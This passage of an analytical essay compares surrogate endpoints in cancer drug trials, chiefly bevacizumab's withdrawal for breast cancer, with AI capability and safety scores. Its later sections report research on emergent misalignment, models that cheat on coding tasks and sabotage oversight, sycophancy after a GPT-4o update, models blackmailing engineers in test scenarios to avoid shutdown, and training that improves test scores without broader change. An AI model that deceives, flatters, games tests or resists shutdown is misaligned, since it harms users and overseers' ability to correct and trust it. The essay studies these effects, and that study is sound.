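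The pooled analysis makes rebound, meaning faster growth after progression, an unlikely explanation for the missing survival gain. It is better evidence than the medians from E2100, which are compatible with rebound. By the figures Amit and colleagues list, median survival exceeded median PFS by 19.3 months without bevacizumab and only 14.9 with it. Rebound would produce this pattern, but so would a drug that delayed the detection of growth without changing the course of the disease. Doctors have seen something similar in brain tumours, where blocking VEGF makes vessels less leaky and can make a tumour look smaller on a scan than it is. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the survival medians are so imprecise.

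Together, the trials suggest that bevacizumab slowed progression less than E2100 indicated, and that patients' long survival after progression would have obscured most of any resulting gain in overall survival. Deaths from the drug's toxicity probably reduced that gain slightly. No trial showed that the drug shortened overall survival, so bevacizumab in breast cancer is not an established case of the surrogate paradox.

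### Colorectal cancer

Bevacizumab has lengthened life in metastatic colorectal cancer. In the main trial, median PFS was 10.6 months with bevacizumab and chemotherapy, compared with 6.2 months with chemotherapy alone. Median survival was 20.3 months compared with 15.6, a gain of 4.7 months, which is slightly more than the 4.4-month gain in PFS. Control patients lived for roughly nine months after progression, about half as long as in E2100, which also made a survival gain easier to detect.

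Later colorectal trials were less consistent. In a trial of 1,401 patients on a newer chemotherapy regimen, bevacizumab delayed progression by 0.9 months and did not significantly lengthen survival. In a smaller trial, it added 2.8 months to median progression-free survival, but median overall survival was 18.9 months in both groups. But among patients who had already had another treatment, it raised median survival from 10.8 to 13 months.

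Su and colleagues pooled the published trials by type of cancer. Bevacizumab improved overall survival in colorectal and lung cancer but not in breast, kidney or pancreatic cancer, although it lengthened PFS in all five. However, more breast cancer patients on the drug were alive after one year. Bevacizumab may have postponed some early deaths, with the difference in survival later disappearing. The one-year difference could also be due to chance, because Su and colleagues examined three outcomes in several cancers.

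PFS predicted the survival benefit fairly well in some colorectal trials but poorly in breast cancer, even though the drug was the same and scans were read in much the same way. Doctors could not have predicted this difference from the drug's mechanism alone, because tumours in both organs need blood vessels. But the diseases differ in how long patients live after progression and what other treatments they can have.

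### Whether a delay is a benefit in itself

Many patients and doctors argued that survival was the wrong test. A woman whose tumours stay stable for longer may have more time without pain and before another round of chemotherapy. *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* (2011) reports that many doctors thought the drug was worth its risks for some women. A panel of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres that writes treatment guidelines, reaffirmed its support for the drug in July 2011. Patients and their families also sent the FDA many accounts of women who had done well on bevacizumab.

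Pazdur accepted that relieving or delaying symptoms would be a direct benefit even if patients lived no longer, but he objected that Genentech had shown neither. The trials had not recorded which symptoms came from progression, and most patients had few or no symptoms when they enrolled. The data also did not support claims of better quality of life. The personal accounts could not show which drug had helped, because every patient had also taken chemotherapy. Some women may have benefited greatly, but no test could identify them in advance.

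Delayed progression could have had value to patients despite the lack of evidence about symptoms, since a trial that does not record when pain begins cannot detect a delay in it. But Genentech was asking women to accept a known risk of serious injury and death, and Pazdur reasonably expected the company to show what they would gain in return. In July 2010, after seeing the results of AVADO and RIBBON-1, the advisory committee voted 12 to 1 for withdrawing the approval. Pazdur's memo that December recommended the same.

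Genentech asked for a hearing, which took place on 28 and 29 June 2011, according to the Federal Register (2012). The committee again voted against the drug, this time unanimously. *Potential withdrawal of bevacizumab for the treatment of breast cancer* (Jones and Ellis, 2011) reports that the committee found bevacizumab neither effective nor safe for this use. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval on 18 November 2011 and called it "a difficult decision", according to PBS NewsHour's *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval* (2011). Karst writes that this was the first time the FDA had withdrawn an accelerated approval after a hearing. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for its other uses, including colorectal cancer.

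Companies had hoped to learn how large a gain in PFS would be enough. Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty* reports that Hamburg declined to set a "bright-line" cutoff. A surrogate threshold effect estimated from past trials could in principle supply one, but it would apply only to a particular disease and type of treatment. A regulator also has to weigh side effects. A three-month delay in progression might justify a drug with mild side effects but not one that kills about one patient in a hundred.

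### The FDA's draft guidance on survival

In August 2025 the FDA proposed that companies assess survival in every randomised cancer trial, even when another measure is the main outcome (*Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*). The agency treats survival as a measure of benefit and safety, because it reflects both the drug's effect on the tumour and the harm from its side effects. It cites several earlier drugs that acted against tumours but appeared to shorten patients' lives through toxicity.

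Under the draft, a company would choose in advance how large an increase in deaths its trial should be able to rule out. For example, it might require the upper limit of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio to be below 1.2. By the standard formula, if the drug had no effect on survival, the trial would need about 940 deaths to have an 80% chance of meeting that limit, which is more than the total number of patients in E2100. Large trials would also check early for harm, so that investigators could stop before many more patients took a dangerous drug.

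E2100 would have passed this example of a safety test, since the upper limit of its confidence interval was 1.05. The draft might not have changed the 2008 decision either. Under the draft, accelerated approval may be the most suitable route when survival data are uncertain but an earlier measure has improved, and the FDA chose that route for bevacizumab. The proposed checks are better suited to catching a drug that increases deaths, like torcetrapib, than one that fails to prevent them. The draft does address the second problem by asking companies to make survival the main outcome whenever feasible.

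Researchers, companies and patient groups welcomed parts of the draft guidance but asked for more examples and more freedom to choose endpoints, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *Stakeholders ask for flexibility, more examples in FDA guidance on overall survival*. The guidance is not binding and is still marked as a draft in the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, which has entries as recent as May 2026.

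Many cancer drugs never undergo the kind of confirmatory trial that bevacizumab failed. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of adult cancer drugs approved over the past two decades. Most of the approvals were regular approvals of existing drugs for new uses, based on surrogates. Unlike accelerated approval, regular approval does not automatically require a company to run another trial to confirm that patients benefit.

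## Where AI capability scores stop short of real-world outcomes

A new AI model's scores on standard tests are usually available within days of its release, but it takes months or years to find out what people achieve with the model or what harm they do with it. People therefore use capability scores as surrogates, like those in drug trials, to predict how useful a model will be and to judge how dangerous it is.

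| | Drug trial | Score for usefulness | Score for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A drug | A new model or an update | A new model or an update |
| Surrogate | HbA1c, for example | Result on a coding test | Result on a biology test |
| Outcome | Heart attacks and deaths | Working software that people use | Injuries and deaths from a biological attack |
| Comparison | Similar patients without the drug | What programmers would produce without the model | What attackers could do without the model |

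If obstacles keep people from turning a model's ability into results, a coding score overstates how useful the model is, and a biology score overstates how dangerous it is. Sometimes, though, the outcome grows while the score stays the same. A coding score then misses a benefit, which is fairly harmless, but a biology score makes the model look safer than it is.

### From a biology test to a biological attack

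A typical biology test covers only a model's knowledge, and several other things have to happen before that knowledge leads to an attack. Someone must want to hurt people and have access to the model. The model's safeguards must let the request through, or the attacker must get round them. The attacker then needs materials, equipment and enough practical skill to carry out the instructions. Even a working weapon would do less harm if health authorities detected the outbreak early and had vaccines or treatments ready.

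How much that knowledge matters depends on the other steps. Suppose that half of the people who attempt a difficult laboratory project without AI find workable instructions, a tenth of those can carry them out, and a fifth of those obtain the materials. Then one person in a hundred succeeds. If a model gave everyone workable instructions but helped with nothing else, the success rate would double to two in a hundred.

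The doubling assumes that people who need the model's help are as skilled in the laboratory as those who don't. The model adds no successes if everyone with enough skill could have found the instructions themselves, or if the instructions are already easy for anyone to find online. The model's score would be the same in every case.

Fleming and DeMets's diagram A, in which the surrogate is not on the causal path, applies when training raises a model's score without making the model more helpful. A model's general ability in biology normally drives both its score and the quality of its help, much as the amount of HIV in a mother's blood drives both her CD4 count and the risk that she infects her child. But if the test questions appeared in the training data, the score can rise without any improvement in the model's ability or its help.

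In diagram B, the surrogate is on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. The AI equivalent is a model that removes one obstacle but leaves others in place, such as a lack of practical skill. The score then overstates the change in the outcome.

In diagram C, the outcome changes by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For AI, one such route is wider access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. If Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone, the danger would rise without any increase in the underlying model's score.

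A developer can also change the safeguards after the tests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, an earlier version, the company blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifiers, the small AI systems that flag risky requests, and cut these blocks by about 85%. The same model became much more useful to people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic kept its blocks on riskier work such as virology, so the danger may have changed little, but repeating the biology test would not have shown whether it had.

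Better tools around a model can have a similar effect. Someone could connect it to automated laboratory equipment, or write an interface that helps beginners ask the right questions. Training can also change how a model behaves, which is more like the drug side effects in diagram D.

### A laboratory trial with novices

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model, so it gets closer to real-world outcomes than a test of the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study in a biology laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

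For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Leading models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests.

Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed one. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. The trial is evidence against the 15-percentage-point gain they expected, because the results are compatible with a gain of at most about 6 points by the usual formula.

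The AI group did better on most of the other measures. In the cell culture task, which required participants to keep human cells alive and growing, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the last four tasks.

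The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results, because so few people had finished.

The results resemble diagram B. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for another task. Novices may not have known enough to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements better than text does.

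Some of the gap may have come from how participants used the models. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their cells. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

In the trial, the investigators supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial therefore could not have detected any help a model might give someone in obtaining materials or planning the whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

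The result is also old by AI standards. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and far stronger ones have appeared since. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. According to Constantin, Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5 could give a would-be maker of biological weapons "significant uplift". The trial is good evidence that written tests overstated what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but it does not show how much today's models would help them.

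### More code, but fewer extra releases

Usefulness is easier to study in software because programmers leave detailed records of their work. They save changes in batches called commits, then submit a pull request so that colleagues can review the changes and add them to the product. They later package the product as a release for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table shows the estimated change after developers adopted every type of tool.

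| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other and more of one adds little without more of the other.

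A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. If AI output *A* and human effort *H* count equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

*final output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Doubling AI output while human effort stays the same raises final output by 21%. Multiplying AI output by ten raises final output by 26%, which is also the most that even unlimited AI output could add. A coding score could keep improving for years with little effect on finished software unless people also reviewed code faster or AI took over the reviewing.

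Releases are not the final outcome either, because people may not use them. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four large online marketplaces. More apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefit could be larger. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial would.

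In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI accounted for a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data do not show how much of it was due to AI.

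The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Human reviewers looked at 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% afterwards. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company met its target, but the target was itself a surrogate and didn't measure any of these changes.

Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But the reversal rate does not measure whether code became harder to maintain. Spending on the main AI tool per pull request also rose more than tenfold, and neither the target nor a coding score includes that cost.

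Neither study measured test scores directly, but both looked at what happened when better models arrived. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on coding followed the timing of major model launches. A study by He and colleagues found no clear additional gain among AI users after three new Claude models, two of which people had regarded as large advances. But that study had few developers without AI left for comparison and could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. The larger study makes it likely that better models increased coding activity, but that much of the gain disappeared in the later steps. Working out how well a score predicts that gain would require comparing many models.

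### Safety benchmarks as chains of proxies

Safety benchmarks have the same problem, though many measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests, rather than what it can do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and described a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers first turn a broad idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a number. Halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

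In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which can count a mildly offensive reply the same as a dangerous one. In 68%, the researchers tested single exchanges, although real users often have long conversations. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often real users make that request. In their example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Its failure rate was therefore about seven times as high for sexual content. But requests for sexual content were also far more common, at 5.9% of real conversations compared with 0.05%. By the formula, the model would comply with a harmful request for sexual content in about 1 in 110 conversations and one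 about self-harm in about 1 in 90,000, a difference of roughly 800 times. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula.)

Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, each fell below an acceptable standard in 12.5% of cases. Yet they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers used it. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about use and do not count actual injuries, but they illustrate diagram C, in which two models with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm.

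### Whether a low score can rule out a danger

Someone who accepts all these criticisms can still defend capability scores, because a model cannot help with something it is unable to do. If skilled testers try hard to get dangerous help from a model and fail, it does not matter how many people have access to it or how weak its safeguards are. This defence requires only that the capability be necessary for the harm, not that scores rise in proportion to harm. On this view, a low score can rule out a danger even though a high score proves little.

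This is a good argument, and it explains why developers test for dangerous capabilities before release. But a model that cannot complete a project may still help a person complete it. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial made frequent mistakes, yet the people using them tended to get further. The harm requires the ability to help a particular person, which depends on what that person already knows, so a model that is useless to a novice might save an expert weeks of work.

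Testers also have to look for every important kind of help a model could give. In the gamma-interferon trial, the drug prevented infections without changing superoxide production, so the laboratory result ruled out one mechanism but not the benefit. Similarly, a model that scores low on designing a weapon might still help with planning or with fixing failed experiments.

A low score can also result from poor testing. The testers may have written bad prompts, allowed too little computing time or left out tools that an attacker would use. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". Even a score obtained with good elicitation can become outdated, because people may find better ways to use a model after its release.

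### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic relies on this kind of argument when it assesses how dangerous its models are. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

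In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts from different months may not be based on exactly the same standard.

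Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.2 in November included an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific projects, with one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of the results. A team of bacteriophage experts produced the best report, but no report so far, with any model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Its output also overstated how novel the ideas were and cited studies of little relevance. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Mythos 5.2 could not replace a rare expert.

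Other results from the same exercise look less reassuring. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Of the 32 participants in the two scenarios, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These are opinions with no control group to check them against, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a randomised trial. But they suggest the model could save skilled people a lot of time without being able to replace them.

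The teams also had serious practical problems, and the software around the model may have caused some of them. If so, the low feasibility ratings partly reflect poor elicitation, and a team with better tools might have done better with the same model.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, since it was only a modest improvement on earlier models, but he objects to the method. He wants Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as crossing the threshold, and he doubts that tests like these will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens. By contrast, the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs specified in advance how large an increase in cardiovascular risk a company had to rule out.

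Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, with the biological safeguards it had already been using, rather than relying on the CB-2 verdict alone.

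## Side effects of AI training that capability scores do not register

Torcetrapib and rosiglitazone improved their surrogates but harmed patients through another mechanism, as in Fleming and DeMets's diagram D. Similarly, training an AI model can raise the intended score and also change how the model behaves in situations the test doesn't cover.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a model can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to give honest criticism but usually offer praise. Most capability tests have right answers, so they register a propensity only if it leads to wrong ones, and a model that flatters its users can still get full marks in mathematics.

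Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. More capability always makes success more likely. If a model's ability is *θ*, a question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises, then:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure. Each question therefore has a lower and an upper limit, and the formula multiplies a curve that rises around the lower limit by one that falls around the upper limit. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 (reckless) to 3 (very cautious), the limits for this question are −3 and 1. With *a* set to 1, the formula predicts that a model at −1 always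 chooses well, a model at 1 does so about half the time, and a model at 3 does so only about 4% of the time.

Researchers measured models' propensities with one set of questions and used them to predict how the models would do on other tasks. Predictions based on both propensities and capabilities were better than predictions based on either alone.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the best-known side effect of AI training in an experiment described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The data did not label the code as insecure.

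The models learned to write insecure code, as the researchers intended, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When told that a user had had enough of their husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The fine-tuned models gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never did so without the extra training. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or intentions.

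*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The educational version contained nearly the same vulnerable code, so the harm seemed to depend on the intention that the answers implied. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than models trained on insecure code without the educational framing, so a loss of safety training alone could not explain the result.

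Betley and colleagues found the problem by accident while studying how well models can describe themselves. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. It then refused to give them a napalm recipe. It gave malicious answers only when they moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, so a test of whether it refused dangerous requests could have missed the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar result for a model trained on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard benchmark of dangerous requests.

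*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect, found at OpenAI, in models that learned to cheat on coding problems during training. This kind of training is more realistic than deliberately teaching a model to write insecure code, which few developers would do. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, yet scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, so that score alone would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

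### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into many features that each tend to respond to a particular theme. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

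Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes bad answers more likely, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens that imitation, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned.

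Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the persona structure behind emergent misalignment exists before fine-tuning. In a small open model, Nadaf found the patterns of activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns left the rate at 27.5%.

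The same blocking also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. If one internal structure produces both the narrow behaviour and the broad harm, then rosiglitazone is the closest parallel among the three drugs, because it lowers blood sugar and causes fluid retention through the same receptor. But Nadaf used the same ratings to measure both behaviours, so a general improvement in the model's answers would have lowered both. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the educational version of the insecure code also did not protect the model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary version.

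In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each test question was from the average of the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no such pattern when they told an ordinary model to play an evil character. The internal changes from training on bad medical advice and on insecure code also had little in common. Removing the change associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

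These findings are evidence against a single "evil" switch that works the same way in every model. They are compatible with a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which training strengthens a character mainly on subjects that resemble the training data. The effect also depends on surface details, since Li and colleagues cut it by about half on average by changing the format of the training data while keeping its content. Because the effect spreads unevenly, test questions far from the training data may reveal nothing. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and small open models, so the rates may be quite different in today's leading models.

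### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had an unmeasured side effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, meaning a tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or those people's own interests. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

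OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward also encouraged agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

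Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

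The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Here the intervention was a new mix of rewards, and the surrogates were the offline tests and users' reactions. The new rewards also made the model more likely to agree with people, which neither surrogate measured. Unlike torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, which did not raise HDL cholesterol, this side effect probably improved users' reactions, because users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

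Rosiglitazone is again the closest comparison. The sycophancy seems to have come from rewarding users' approval, which OpenAI did want, so a stronger reward for approval would probably have made it worse. Some willingness to please is useful in an assistant, but too much of it caused harm, as in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model. OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update harmed, so the comparison applies only to how the problem arose, not to how serious it was.

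OpenAI's tests also failed to detect a sillier side effect, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Further training then spread the habit to other personalities. No test score fell, so people noticed the problem only as the mentions became more frequent.

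### Training on cases like the test

Training can also improve a score for good behaviour without improving behaviour much outside the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The test used scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

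They first generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action, which helped only a little. Training on responses that also gave ethical reasons for the choice worked much better. They then tried a different kind of data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows how often the model took a harmful action in the test after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

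| Added training data | Amount | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, harmful action avoided | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. They report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on such audits. The model trained on advice did best, although its training data looked much less like the test. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how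 Claude should act, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, shows the same problem. Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

The intervention here was training on scenarios like the test, and the score was the rate of harmful actions in them. The training seems to have improved the score by teaching the model how to act in that type of scenario, without changing its behaviour more widely. The researchers noticed this because they kept a second measure that they did not train on. This fits diagram D poorly, because the training had no known harmful side effect. Bevacizumab in breast cancer is the nearest match, since it improved progression-free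 survival but no trial showed that it lengthened patients' lives. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

The advice training did better on a second surrogate measure, but this does not show that it prevents harm in the real world. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that audits of this kind "are only proxies for real-world misalignment".

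### What "off-target" can mean for a model

A drug has an intended target, and chemists can check what else it binds to. AI training has no equivalent target inside the model. A developer supplies examples or rewards, and the training procedure adjusts millions or billions of the model's internal numbers in whatever way improves the result, without anyone choosing in advance which ones should change. An "off-target" effect of training can therefore only mean a change beyond the behaviour the developer intended.

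Even that definition depends on how one describes the intention. Sycophancy was off-target if OpenAI meant to help users, but on-target if it meant to earn their approval. Persona features might eventually provide something more like a receptor, but researchers found them by studying models after training, and they still disagree about how much these features explain.

It is still useful to ask whether a developer can get the intended change without the unwanted one. Drug researchers answer that question by testing related compounds, and Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did something similar by varying how they trained five open models. They taught the models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they also gave it on others, such as DIY. The two rates were related by a simple formula:

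*Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)*

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope, *β*, measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. If *α* is −1 and *β* is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of DIY questions. If the medical figure were 84%, the DIY figure would be about 34%.

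Standard ways of restraining the training barely changed the slope, and they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn the original lesson less well. A model processes text through a series of layers, and choosing which layers to train worked better. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers but 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So developers may be able to separate some of the intended effect from the side effect, as chemists hope to do with drugs that act on PPAR-gamma. But sycophancy spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

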